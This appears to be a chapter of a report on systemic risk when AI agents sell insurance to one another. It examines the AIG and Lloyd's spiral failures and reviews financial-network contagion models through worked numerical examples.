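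The boldest agents eventually fail, but it can take a long time. Suppose 1,000 agents stake everything on the 60% bet each round and another 1,000 stake a fifth of their wealth. Their results are independent, and their winnings come from outside the group. After ten rounds, only about six of the bold agents are left, but each has $1.02 million, and together they hold roughly 80% of the group's money. By round 20, there is a 96% chance that every bold agent has failed. If other agents choose an insurer by its wealth or record after round ten, they will pick one of the six survivors, which will probably fail soon.

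AI agents could play such rounds quickly, but storms would still come no more often than they do now. An agent that sells insurance against a storm with a 5% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without a claim. Until the storm comes, an agent that charges too little to survive it looks better than a rival that charges enough.

### When failed agents come back

These theories treat ruin as permanent, but an operator can put new money into a failed agent or start a copy. Suppose one operator owns 1,000 agents, and each stakes its entire $1,000 on an independent bet with a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it. About 600 win, leaving the operator with $1.2 million, which it divides equally among the survivors and 400 new copies for the next round. Although about 40% of the agents fail each round, the operator's wealth grows by almost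 20%, far more than the 2% a single agent can achieve. Boldness survives because the operator has spread its risk over many agents.

This works only if the bets are independent. If all 1,000 agents bet on the same event, or make the same mistake because they share a model, the operator has a 40% chance each round of losing everything. An operator could protect itself by keeping money outside the agents. If it had $5 million in total and gave the agents $1 million, it would be following the 20% rule even if every agent bet all it had.

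Developers may also copy other people's agents. After ten rounds of the 60% bet, an agent that stakes 20% can have at most about $6,200, even if it wins every time, while each bold survivor has over $1 million. If any bold agents survive, a developer who copies the richest agent will therefore copy a bold one. Copying can replace the bold agents that go bankrupt, so bold betting can spread even if no individual agent lasts long. Copying most easily outpaces bankruptcy when failures are rare, as they are in insurance against disasters.

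For an operator that gambles only with its own money, refinancing is a business expense, but an insurer's failure also leaves claims unpaid. If the warehouse insurer fails after the storm and its operator starts a copy with $50,000 of new capital, the copy can sell policies the next day, but it doesn't owe the 20 warehouses anything unless the law or a contract makes it take on the old debts.

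## What made AIG and the Lloyd's syndicates into hubs

Two insurance failures show how risk that many firms trade away can end up in a few hubs. In 2008 the American insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on credit default swaps and needed a government rescue. In the late 1980s, underwriters at Lloyd's of London reinsured each other in circles, and a run of disasters brought heavy losses to some of them. Both cases are well documented and can explain how these hubs formed. Economists study them because they ended badly, however, so they don't show how often hubs fail. Munich Re, another hub, has reinsured other insurers since the 1880s and came through 2008 without a rescue.

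### What AIG sold and who bought it

AIG had $1.06 trillion of assets at the end of 2007, and much of its business was ordinary life, property and liability insurance. The swaps came from a unit called AIG Financial Products, which had offices in Connecticut and London. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, list the debt that the unit had insured by then:

| Type of debt | Amount insured |
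|---|---|
| Loans to companies | $230 billion |
| Prime home mortgages | $149 billion |
| Multisector CDOs | $78 billion |
| Corporate bonds and bundled corporate loans | $70 billion |
| Total | $527 billion |

European banks bought most of the cover on company loans and prime mortgages, mainly to satisfy their regulators. Under the international rules of the time, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, but only $1.60 if another bank guaranteed the loan. Habayeb's internal AIG memo, *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, explains that AIG sold these swaps through Banque AIG, a bank it owned in Europe. The buyers could then lend more with the same capital. This $379 billion of cover turned out to be fairly safe, and AIG lost only 0.1% of the insured amount in 2008.

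The $78 billion on multisector CDOs caused most of the trouble. A CDO, or collateralised debt obligation, collects the payments from a pool of debts and divides them into slices. AIG insured top slices. If a $1 billion pool has a top slice of $700 million, the lower slices absorb the first $300 million of losses. Multisector CDOs pooled several kinds of debt, but much of it was mortgages, including subprime loans to people with poor credit.

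The main buyers of this cover were banks that created or held CDOs. Goldman Sachs was AIG's biggest customer, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report. The bailout's inspector general found, in a report quoted on Goldman's website, that Goldman had sold matching protection to its own clients. Goldman was therefore a middleman, much like the intermediaries in Farboodi's model, and AIG kept the risk that Goldman passed on.

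AIG charged about 0.12% of the insured amount per year, or $1.2 million on $1 billion of bonds. Its main selling point was its top credit rating, which only six private companies in the United States held. Gene Park, a managing director at the unit, told the Commission that nobody wants disaster cover from a firm that may not survive the disaster. Buyers trusted the rating, so AIG posted no collateral when it signed a swap.

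AIG agreed to post collateral later if the insured bonds fell in price or if the rating agencies downgraded it. Goldman could demand collateral once the bonds had lost more than 4% of their value, as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. Société Générale had to wait for a fall of 8%, while RBS could demand collateral after any fall. Specialist bond insurers such as MBIA and Ambac could not offer such terms, because insurance rules stopped them from paying out before an actual loss.

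A buyer comparing insurers would have had good reason to choose AIG. It had $96 billion of equity, so Howard's rule that risk tolerance is about one-sixth of equity would give it a risk tolerance of $16 billion. It looked like the large, well-funded risk-bearer that Greenspan and the IMF expected to make the banking system safer.

### From the first collateral call to the rescue

AIG lost its top rating in the spring of 2005, after auditors discovered that it had manipulated its earnings. Maurice Greenberg, who had to leave as chief executive that year, later told the Commission that this would have been a logical time to cut back on swaps. McDonald and Paulson found that AIG instead wrote more than half of its multisector swaps after two downgrades in 2005. The unit reportedly decided to stop that December but still completed deals already under way.

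House prices began to fall in 2006. On 26 July 2007, Nicolas Friedman of Goldman warned colleagues of a coming demand in an email titled *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products*. Goldman had just cut its valuation of some of the insured bonds from 6 points below face value to between 20 and 25 points below, before other dealers did. It sent AIG an invoice for $1.8 billion the next day, according to a teaching case from WDI Publishing.

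AIG disputed the valuations, and because the bonds rarely traded, there was no market price to settle the argument. ProPublica's *AIG’s Downward Spiral* records that Goldman asked for $1.5 billion in August and AIG agreed to post $450 million. That summer the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, told investors that he could not see a realistic scenario of "losing $1 in any of those transactions".

AIG reported a loss of $11.5 billion on its swaps for 2007. In May 2008 the three main rating agencies downgraded it, and it raised $20 billion from investors. In July and August, AIG used an estimated $9.3 billion of its cash to post collateral and to support its life insurance companies, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011).

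McDonald and Paulson give the collateral calls on the multisector swaps over the final months:

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 12 September | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 15 September | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 16 September | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

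On Monday 15 September, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and all three agencies downgraded AIG again. Under many of the contracts, the downgrade alone entitled buyers to more collateral. Total demands rose by $8.6 billion over the weekend, and Société Générale accounted for $5.5 billion of that. AIG could not borrow enough privately, and on 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

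The government eventually made $182.3 billion available, but AIG never used all of it. The most paid out at any one time was $141.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). Part of the support went to Maiden Lane III, a company set up by the New York Fed, which bought the insured bonds from AIG's customers in return for cancelling their swaps.

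Press reports said the swap buyers had received $62 billion of taxpayers' money. McDonald and Paulson think this exaggerates the benefit. About $18.5 billion of it was collateral that AIG had posted before the rescue, which the buyers could have kept in a bankruptcy. Another $26.8 billion paid for the bonds at their estimated market value. That leaves the collateral AIG paid after the rescue, which McDonald and Paulson estimate at $17.7 billion for all its swaps. AIG's published list of payments (AIG 2009) gives a higher figure, $22.4 billion.

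The same list shows Maiden Lane III paying $6.9 billion to Société Générale, $5.6 billion to Goldman and $3.1 billion to Merrill Lynch. Goldman received almost $13 billion altogether, according to ThinkAdvisor's *AIG Names Aid Beneficiaries* (2009), but $4.8 billion of that came from securities lending, a different business.

### Why AIG took on so much risk

A seller with normal caution and a bad forecast would have charged the same low price as AIG, so the price alone doesn't show that AIG minded risk less than other firms. A fee of 0.12% a year adds up to 1.2% of the insured amount over ten years. A risk-neutral seller could accept that for a bond with a 10% chance of losing 12% of its value, because the expected loss is also 1.2%. A cautious seller could accept the same fee if it wrongly thought the chance of a loss was close to zero.

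AIG looks more like an optimistic insurer than a bold one. Park told the Commission that the unit tried to arrange deals that were "virtually riskless" and collect a small premium. The unit made no provision for a fall in the bonds' prices, and AIG had no committee for liquidity risk, the danger of running out of cash, until 2007. A firm that knew it was making a huge bet would probably have prepared for the collateral calls.

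Pay may have encouraged the optimism. The staff who sold the swaps received a share of each year's new earnings as bonuses, while any losses would come years later and fall on shareholders. Cassano sometimes earned twice as much as AIG's chief executive. So the second view, in which sellers have little to lose, describes the unit's staff quite well, even though AIG had $96 billion at stake.

The bonds lost far less than their 2008 prices suggested, but AIG's managers were still wrong to insist that they would pay in full if everyone waited. Maiden Lane III bought the bonds in late 2008 for 47% of face value, collected interest and repayments, and sold what was left, mostly in 2012, for an overall return of 35%. By October 2014, losses had reduced the bonds' original face value by 12% and affected 59% of the bonds, and more than a third of the original principal was still outstanding. AIG's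 fees of 0.12% a year would have taken a century to cover a 12% loss.

AIG was therefore both short of cash and wrong about the bonds. In 2008 it lost $99.3 billion across all its businesses, slightly more than its equity at the start of the year.

Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports that the Commission put much of the blame on deregulation. Federal law barred state insurance regulators from supervising the swaps. If regulators had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold reserves and could not have promised to post collateral. This would probably have slowed the collapse, and the reserve requirement might have led AIG to sell fewer swaps. It might not have prevented large losses, because the Commission also lists MBIA and Ambac, both regulated insurers, among the biggest losers.

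Regulation also helped create the demand, because banks could reduce their capital requirements by buying a swap from a highly rated seller, whether or not they were worried about the loans. Buyers also knew little about AIG's other promises. Its 2006 annual report gave a total for its swaps but did not mention the multisector ones, which AIG first disclosed in August 2007. This resembles the hidden selling in Acharya and Bisin's model, although AIG seems to have misjudged its own ability to pay rather than planned to default.

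A different explanation is that half of the problem came from AIG's securities lending rather than its swaps. AIG's life insurance companies lent bonds to banks in exchange for cash, usually for a month at a time, and another AIG unit invested the cash. By the end of 2007, that unit had put 65% of the money into assets that depended on house prices or on people repaying their debts. When the banks returned the bonds and asked for their cash, AIG could not sell these assets at an acceptable price. It had to return $5.2 billion on 15 September 2008 alone, and securities lending lost about $21 billion that year.

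At least $58 billion of the government's support for AIG went to problems from securities lending. Without the rescue, eight of AIG's 11 largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative capital. AIG might have needed help even if it had never sold a swap on a mortgage bond.

The securities lending unit bought mortgage assets faster after 2005, just as the swap unit decided to stop adding to its exposure. The two units could lose together without a contract between them, and so could separate firms across the market. McDonald and Paulson estimate that, counting the swaps, 24% of AIG's assets depended on real estate, compared with 21% at Citigroup and 32% at Bank of America. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that when AIG stopped selling protection on new deals, securities firms kept the top slices themselves. Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and UBS then lost heavily on them.

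These facts support the view that similarity among firms matters more than hubs. Rating agencies, banks and AIG all accepted the assumption behind CDO models that mortgages in different regions would rarely default together. AIG's position as a hub determined who lost money on $78 billion of bonds and concentrated the collateral calls at one firm, but it did not cause the bonds to lose value.

### One loss that went round in circles

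Lloyd's of London is a marketplace rather than a company. In the 1980s the insurers there were syndicates, each run by a professional underwriter and funded by wealthy people called Names. Names had unlimited liability and could lose everything they owned, so limited liability cannot explain why the syndicates became hubs.

The syndicates sold each other excess-of-loss reinsurance. An insurer with this cover pays the first part of any loss, up to a fixed amount, and the reinsurer pays the rest, up to a limit. Reinsurers also bought this kind of cover, often from one another, so a claim could come back to a syndicate that had already passed it on. Insurers called this the London Market Excess of Loss (LMX) spiral.

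Suppose syndicate A insures an oil rig and a fire there costs A $100 million. A has bought reinsurance from B, B from C, and C from A. Each pays the first $10 million of its own claims. A and C have each bought $200 million of cover above that, but B has bought only $100 million.

1. A pays $10 million and claims $90 million from B.
2. B pays $10 million and claims $80 million from C.
3. C pays $10 million and claims $70 million from A.
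4. A has already paid its $10 million, so it claims the whole $70 million from B.
5. B has only $20 million of cover left. It claims that from C and bears the other $50 million.
6. C passes the $20 million to A, and A passes it to B. B has no cover left and has to bear it.

| Syndicate | Claims received | Recovered from reinsurer | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $190 million | $180 million | $10 million |
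| B | $180 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| C | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million |
| Total | $470 million | $370 million | $100 million |

The fire still costs $100 million, but it produces $470 million of claims. B bears most of the loss because it ran out of cover first, even though it never insured the rig and has the same attitude to risk as the others. Pinsent Masons' *Equitas v RQ*, a law firm's account of a later court case, describes real claims circulating in the same way until they reached the participants with no cover left.

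B's obvious response would be to buy more reinsurance. If it doubled its cover to $200 million, its loss would fall to $10 million, A's would rise to $80 million, and total claims would increase to $670 million. Every syndicate therefore has a reason to buy more cover than its neighbours, although the extra cover only shifts the loss between syndicates and adds claims.

With excess-of-loss cover, a syndicate that has paid its first $10 million passes on everything else, so the claim doesn't shrink until one of them runs out of cover. If each syndicate had instead passed on half of every claim, as the insurer does in the warehouse example, the claims would have shrunk at every step and added up to $200 million. A, B and C would have borne about $57 million, $29 million and $14 million.

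The circle also makes reinsurance hard to price. B receives $180 million of claims from a $100 million fire. An underwriter who believed that only a much bigger disaster could cause such claims would have thought them very unlikely and charged too little. Some specialist underwriters at Lloyd's did not know about the spiral in 1987, and even those who wrote this kind of business did not fully understand its effects.

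In July 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The direct loss to the London market was about $1 billion, but by the early 1990s it had produced at least $10 billion of gross claims, and some people expected the total to reach $30 billion. Most of these claims were for the same loss, counted again each time one insurer passed it to another through reinsurance. Lloyd's is thought to have carried 55% of the final loss.

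More disasters followed before the market had dealt with that one. CMS Law-Now's *Oil on troubled waters* (2004) lists four in 1989: a pipeline explosion that damaged a platform off Louisiana, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Hurricane Hugo and a petrochemical plant explosion. In 1990 Iraq seized Kuwait Airways' aircraft, which cost insurers over $500 million. A 1986 study had estimated that Lloyd's would have borne only about 15% of the losses if a major storm had hit the United States in 1984. Lloyd's bore an estimated 36% of the losses from Hugo.

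Some syndicates lost an estimated £3.5 billion on this type of business between 1989 and 1992. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) calls the unwinding of the spiral a key factor in the crisis Lloyd's faced in the early 1990s.

Some underwriters may have entered this business because they had an appetite for risk, but the spiral could have formed without it, since the way contracts fit together can turn syndicates with equal risk tolerance into hubs. Unlimited liability did not prevent the spiral, because the underwriters chose the contracts and the Names paid the losses. AI agents would also make decisions with other people's money, so making principals fully liable might not be enough unless they can see and control what their agents sign.

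### Who has sold credit protection since 2008

Sales of credit default swaps have remained concentrated. *The Network Structure of the CDS Market and Its Determinants* (Tuomas Peltonen, Martin Scheicher and Guillaume Vuillemey, 2014) maps who had traded with whom in swaps on 642 banks, governments and other borrowers. The network centred on 14 major dealers. A large share of the other investors had bought more protection than they had sold, so the risk collected in relatively few firms.

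*Concentrated Capital Losses and the Pricing of Corporate Credit Risk* (Siriwardane, 2014) found that the five largest net sellers in the US market accounted for nearly half of all net selling. The published version, *Limited Investment Capital and Credit Spreads* (Siriwardane, 2019), found that when sellers had to make large payments on their existing swaps, they had less capital to support new ones, and the price of protection rose. These payments explained 12% of the weekly changes in price, compared with 18% for the standard measures of borrowers' health.

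*OTC Intermediaries* (Eisfeldt et al., 2023) estimates what would happen if the dealer that sold the most protection left a market where a core of dealers trade with each other and with customers. In the model, prices rose by 24% between dealers and by 11% for customers. The remaining dealers already held more risk, relative to what they could bear, than the one that left, so they were less willing to sell protection.

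The largest seller in the model also has the greatest capacity for risk, but Eisfeldt and her co-authors inferred that capacity from how much each dealer had sold. The result is therefore weak evidence that risk goes to those best able to bear it. A dealer that sold a lot because it underestimated the risk would also appear to have a great capacity for it, as AIG might well have in 2005.

These studies mostly cover the market after the reforms that followed the crisis, including wider use of central clearing. They show that concentration was not unique to AIG. None shows that the large sellers were unsafe, and a 24% price rise after a large seller leaves is much milder than a default.

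### What could happen again among AI agents

The cause most likely to recur is misjudging losses that happen together, since AI agents that share a model could all make the same mistake about storms or software faults. An insurer and its customers might then agree on a price that is much too low, and a second opinion from another copy of the model might not reveal the problem.

Agents could also buy cover mainly to satisfy a rule, as the European banks did, though the rule would not have to come from a government. Suppose an online marketplace admits only agents that carry insurance against failed deliveries. A principal who just wants access will choose the cheapest policy the marketplace accepts and won't check very hard whether the insurer can pay. If the marketplace approves insurers too leniently, thousands of agents could end up with the same weak one.

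Buyers could again accept a trusted name in place of collateral. A newly created agent has no record comparable to AIG's, but a guarantee from a large parent company could have the same effect. AIG Financial Products relied on such a guarantee from its own parent. Buyers would then judge the parent's reputation, which might change slowly while the agent sold a great deal of cover.

Reinsurance circles could form faster among agents than they did at Lloyd's. An agent that looks for the cheapest reinsurance has no reason to notice that the seller has bought cover from one of its own customers. But a computer can easily find circles if it has access to all the contracts. Ling and colleagues traced circular payments among millions of transactions on a public blockchain, and a similar search could find reinsurance circles. It would fail if agents kept their contracts private, or if only some of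 the contracts in a circle were on the blockchain.

Some of the causes depended more on human institutions. AI agents don't earn annual bonuses, but their operators might, so the temptation to sell risky cover for quick profit could move from the trader to the operator. The capital rules that made AIG's swaps attractive to European banks have no equivalent yet for AI agents. The Names at Lloyd's depended on underwriters whose contracts they rarely saw. A principal could read an AI agent's contracts much more easily, but probably won't if the agent signs thousands a day.

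Another difference is speed, because automatic contracts between agents could settle a whole chain of claims in minutes. Exxon settled with its insurers in 1997, eight years after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and Mondaq's *LMX Spiral Claims* describes reinsurers still arguing in court over such claims in 2009. AIG had almost 14 months between Goldman's first demand and the rescue, and used some of that time to raise $20 billion. Faster settlement would avoid decades of litigation, but it would also give a hub that was short of cash much less time to raise it.

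## When a hub fails, do the losses spread or stop?

When a hub fails, its clients lose money. Whether they fail too depends mainly on how much capital they have relative to what the hub fails to pay them. Economists have proved results of this kind for networks of banks. Simulations with real bank data usually find that one failure causes few others, unless something besides unpaid debts adds to the damage. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI agents that owe each other money, so this section relies on theorems, bank data and worked examples.

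### Working out who pays what

One agent's ability to pay can depend on a second agent, which may itself be waiting for money from the first. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments together. Each agent pays the lesser of what it owes and what it has, including what it receives from other agents. If it can't pay in full, its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims. In symbols, agent i pays:

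pᵢ = min(dᵢ, cᵢ + Σ aⱼᵢ pⱼ)

Here dᵢ is what the agent owes, cᵢ is what it has from outside the network, and aⱼᵢ is the fraction of agent j's payments that goes to agent i. Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies the rule for every agent at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one. One can find it by assuming that everyone pays in full, reducing the payments of the agents that can't, and repeating until nothing changes.

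Suppose a hub owes 25 to each of four buyers after a storm (amounts in this section's examples are in thousands of dollars). The hub has only 60, so each buyer receives 15. A buyer with outside assets of 50 and debts of 67 now has 65 and fails. A buyer with the same outside assets but debts of 63 survives. Both lost 10 because of the hub, which was more than the first buyer's cushion of 8 but less than the second's cushion of 12.

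The clearing rule moves losses around without adding to them. Suppose the hub had 108 before it lost 48, and each of the four buyers owes 67 to outsiders. The hub's owner loses 8, the buyers lose 8 each, and the outsiders lose 2 on each buyer. Five agents have failed instead of one, but the losses still total 48. More failures do extra harm only if failure itself causes losses, for example because a warehouse stops running until its owner replaces the agent.

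### A ring, a full network and separate groups

To see the effect of the pattern of debts, suppose five agents each have 50 of outside assets and owe 42 to outsiders, whom they pay first. Each also owes 100 to other agents and is owed 100 by them, so its cushion is again 8. One agent then loses some of its outside assets.

In a ring, each agent owes the whole 100 to the next one. If the first agent loses 30, it is 22 short when it pays the second. The second uses up its cushion and is 14 short, and the third is 6 short. The fourth absorbs the remaining shortfall with 2 to spare, so three agents fail.

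If every agent instead owes 25 to each of the other four, the first agent's shortfall of 22 costs each of them 5.5. This is less than each one's cushion, so only the first agent fails. But a loss of 48 is more than all five cushions combined, and every agent fails in both networks.

A third possibility is to split the agents into a pair and a group of three, with full links inside each group and none between them. The table shows what happens if a member of the pair takes the loss. The first row shows the earlier hub, whose buyers each have debts of 67.

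| Pattern of debts | Loss of 30 | Loss of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub with four buyers | 1 agent fails, outsiders lose nothing | 5 fail, outsiders lose 8 |
| Ring | 3 fail, outsiders lose nothing | 5 fail, outsiders lose 8 |
| Everyone linked | 1 fails, outsiders lose nothing | 5 fail, outsiders lose 8 |
| Pair and group of three | 2 fail, outsiders lose 14 | 2 fail, outsiders lose 32 |

When the hub itself takes the loss, the hub network does the same as the network with all the links, because in both the failing agent has four equal creditors. The hub network does better when a buyer takes the loss, because buyers owe nothing to other agents and so don't pass the loss on to them. Separate groups save three agents from the large loss, but only by making outsiders bear 32 instead of 8. In an agent market, the outsiders would include the customers and suppliers of the firms that use the agents,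 so counting only failed agents would make separation look better than it is.

*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that this pattern holds generally for banks of equal size that owe each other enough. The turning point is a loss equal to the number of banks times each bank's cushion, or 5 × 8 = 40 in the example. For smaller losses, the ring is the most fragile network and the fully linked one is the safest. For larger losses, the fully linked network is as fragile as the ring, and groups of banks with weak links between them are less fragile. Each default in the model destroys the future returns of a project the bank had to abandon, so total losses grow with the number of defaults.

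If several banks take the same loss at once, the turning point is divided by the number of banks. The full network in the example absorbs a loss of 30 to one agent, but if two agents each lose 30, all five fail. A common exposure can therefore cause losses to spread through a network that would have absorbed a loss to one agent.

A large hub also lowers the turning point, measured as a share of the hub's assets. Suppose a hub has four times the assets and debts of each of its four partners, and the partners trade only with the hub. Everyone fails if the hub loses more than 32% of its outside assets. If five agents of equal size all trade with each other instead, one of them would have to lose more than 80% of its outside assets for all five to fail.

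Acemoglu and colleagues also derived a measure of how exposed each bank is to a particular bank's failure. It is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from the first bank to the failed one, where each step goes from a bank to one of its debtors with a probability proportional to the size of the debt. A lower average means more exposure, and after a large loss every bank whose average is below a certain threshold fails. The most dangerous bank is the one that all the others reach in few steps. The usual measures of a bank's importance in a network can rank a different bank highest.

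### Insurance that can spread a crisis

The idea that full links protect against small shocks is older. *Financial Contagion* (Allen and Gale, 2000) models four regions whose banks don't know how many depositors will withdraw early. When two regions have high demand for cash, the other two have low demand, so banks insure themselves by holding deposits in each other's regions. This works perfectly as long as total demand stays the same.

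If total demand rises slightly above the available cash, the deposits no longer help, because banks create no new cash by withdrawing from each other. Some bank has to sell long-term assets at a loss. When every region has links to all the others, each sells a little and the crisis ends, but when regions have links only to their neighbours, the neighbours bear the whole loss, fail, and pass the crisis on. Allen and Gale also found no contagion when the links were incomplete and few, as with the separate groups above.

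Whether to link everyone or keep groups apart therefore depends on how often large losses occur. If each of the five agents is equally likely to take the loss, separate groups suffer 2.6 failures on average, whether the loss is 30 or 48. Linking everyone leads to one failure after a loss of 30 and five after a loss of 48, so it causes fewer failures on average only if fewer than 40% of losses are 48.

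Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo studied this trade-off in general in *Risk Sharing and Contagion in Networks* (2017). They found that firms do best in one densely connected network when very large losses are extremely rare, as with a bell curve, and in small separate groups when losses have fat tails, meaning that very large ones are more common. Late deliveries at unrelated warehouses are closer to the first case and storms to the second, so the same agents could need a different network for each risk.

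Links other than debts can also spread losses. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) modelled firms that own shares in each other. When a firm loses money, its shareholders lose value even if it still pays all its debts, and any shareholder that fails as a result adds bankruptcy costs to the losses. They found that cascades can be worst at intermediate levels of diversification, because a failure can't spread far when there are very few links, and when there are very many, each firm owns too little of any other for a single failure to ruin it.

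### Why rare cascades can be wide

In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Gai and Kapadia (2008) studied large networks of banks with random links. They pessimistically assumed that a failed bank pays its creditors nothing, and they spread each bank's claims evenly over its debtors. Suppose an agent has claims of 100 on others and a cushion of 8. If it has five debtors, one default costs it 20 and ruins it. If it has 20 debtors, one default costs it only 5, so it survives one default but not two.

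Diversifying across more debtors makes a cascade less likely to start, but allows it to reach more agents once it is under way. If 1% of agents have failed at random, an agent with five debtors has a 4.9% chance of being ruined, compared with 1.7% for an agent with 20. If 20% have failed, the chance is 67% for the agent with five debtors and 93% for the agent with 20, which has almost certainly lost money on at least two of them.

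Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile". A network may survive several large shocks and then collapse after a similar one that hits a weak point, so past survival is weak evidence that it will withstand the next crisis. Hubs make the outcomes even more uneven. *Mapping systemic risk* (2014) found that when a few banks have a very large number of links, the number of failures from a single shock has a fat tail, meaning that most shocks cause little damage but a few cause an enormous amount.

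The banks in this model can't react while the crisis spreads. Gai and Kapadia defend this assumption by arguing that real crises move faster than banks can change their contracts. That argument is weaker for AI agents, which might cut their exposure within seconds. It is unclear whether this would help, because an agent that gets its money out early may leave less for the others.

### How much contagion adds on average

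These models show that cascades can happen, but not how much damage they do. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013; journal version 2015) puts upper limits on that damage. It compares a network of banks with the same banks after removing all the debts between them, while keeping each bank's capital unchanged. One can calculate the limits from a few facts about each bank, without knowing who owes whom.

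The first result limits the damage one bank can do. The limit is the bank's outside assets minus its capital, multiplied by the share of its debts that it owes to other banks. If a group of banks has more total capital than this, the first bank's failure can't bring down the whole group through unpaid debts alone. For the hub with 108, which owes everything to its four buyers, the limit is 100. The buyers have only 32 in combined capital, so the hub can bring them all down. If the hub owed 30 to the buyers and 70 to outsiders, the limit would be 30. Even if the hub lost everything, each buyer would lose only 7.5 and survive.

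Using 2011 data on the 50 largest banks in a European stress test, Glasserman and Young found that the failure of a typical bank couldn't topple a group of others with more than 3.2 times its capital. They also found that one of the five largest banks and a pair of others were more likely to all fail from their own separate losses than from the large bank's failure spreading to the pair, unless the pair came near the bottom of the list of 50.

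Their second result limits the extra loss that the network causes on average. If each bank has at most a chance δ of failing from its own losses, and owes at most a share β of its debts to other banks, the average loss rises by at most a factor of:

1 + δ ÷ (1 − β)

With a 1% chance of failure and an estimated largest share of 43%, the network adds at most 1.75%. This figure counts every unpaid debt as a loss, including debts between banks, so if anything it overstates the damage.

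Simulations give similar results. Glasserman and Young cite earlier studies that found it hard to generate contagion from unpaid debts between banks, including Furfine's in 2003 and Degryse and Nguyen's 2004 study of Belgian banks. *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network* (2026) used actual exposures between banking groups in the euro area and simulated the failure of each group in turn. Most groups caused no further defaults, even though forced sales in the model could push down prices. The groups that did cause others to fail came from only five countries.

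### Why the same limits may not protect agents

The 1.75% limit would be much higher for agents that mainly insure each other. Suppose each insurer has a 6.7% chance of failing, as the hub with $60,000 did in the five-agent pool, and owes up to 90% of its debts to other agents. The formula then limits the extra loss from the network to 67%. If a hub owes all its debts to agents, the formula gives no limit. These limits are not predictions, and the actual extra loss could be far smaller, but the low limit for banks depends on how much they owe to depositors and other outsiders.

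An average can also obscure rare, very large losses. A cascade that happened once in 10,000 periods and cost 100 times the average loss would add only 1% to the average. Glasserman and Young's low limit is therefore compatible with the rare, wide cascades that Gai and Kapadia describe. Anyone setting capital requirements would care about both the average loss and the rare cascades.

The theorem on average losses also excludes fat tails. Glasserman and Young show that if large losses are independent and fat-tailed, one enormous loss that topples several banks can be more likely than separate losses at each of them. They also give an example in which the fat-tailed losses are related and separate failures are again the more likely cause. Storm insurers would need to know which case applies to them.

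Acemoglu and colleagues object that Glasserman and Young's model has no outside creditors who are paid first, which limits how large a shock can be and therefore how far it can spread. In the fully linked network of five agents, a loss of 48 makes all five fail if outsiders are paid first. If outsiders and agents rank equally, only the first agent fails. It pays everyone about 72% of what it owes, so each of the other agents loses about 7, less than its cushion of 8. The outsiders bear about 12 of the loss instead of 8.

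Glasserman and Young reply that ranking creditors this way is hard to justify for banks, because outsiders and other banks often hold the same kind of debt. For AI agents, the ranking would depend on their contracts and the law. If an agent had to pay shoppers and suppliers before other agents, Acemoglu and colleagues' model would fit better.

### Costs, forced sales and runs

Besides unpaid debts, a failure can spread through lawyers' fees, delays and interrupted business, which can make a failed agent's creditors lose more than its original shortfall. Suppose these costs add 50 cents to every dollar of shortfall. In the hub example, the smaller loss in the table, 30, leaves the hub 22 short, and the added costs raise its creditors' total loss to 33. Each of the four buyers then loses 8.25 instead of 5.5, and all of them fail, so the whole network fails.

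Glasserman and Young found that such costs have to be high to matter much on average. With the same 50-cent surcharge, which they consider large, their limit for European banks rises only from 1.75% to 4.2%. Fifty cents might not be large for AI agents that sign long chains of contracts nobody has read, since working out who owes what could be expensive. But the costs might also be unusually small if the contracts settle automatically.

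Forced sales can have a similar effect even when the failed agent's creditors lose less. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020) describes how a failing bank has to sell assets quickly, which lowers their price and hurts every other bank that owns them. After the hub's loss of 30, each buyer has 2.5 of its cushion left. If all of a buyer's outside assets are in a token that the hub is selling, a fall of just over 5% in the token's price would ruin it, though neither that fall nor the unpaid claim would have done so alone.

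The danger is greater if banks trade with others that hold similar investments, as German banks tended to do. Jackson and Pernoud point out that when one bank fails, its partner has often already lost money on the same investments, then loses more as prices fall, and then isn't repaid what the failed bank owes it. An agent market in which hubs and clients hold the same few tokens would have this problem even if every contract were small.

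Fear of a failure can cause losses before anyone defaults. If a hub's capital shrinks, its promises become less valuable, and clients that report their assets at market prices must write those promises down. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, estimated that about two thirds of the losses from weak counterparties in 2007–2009 came from such write-downs and a third from defaults. Glasserman and Young, who cite this estimate, think write-downs are a considerably more important channel than chains of defaults. A simulation that passes on losses only after a default will miss most of the losses.

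Even a healthy network can fail if everyone expects it to. Suppose two agents each have just enough cash to pay their outside creditors, and also owe each other 25. If the two debts are settled together, they cancel and both agents can pay their creditors. If each agent waits for the other's payment, neither can pay and both default, although neither has lost any money. Acemoglu and colleagues mention a similar case as a rare exception to their proof that only one set of payments is possible. Jackson and Pernoud treat such self-fulfilling failures as a separate kind of crisis, which can start without any change in the value of the underlying investments.

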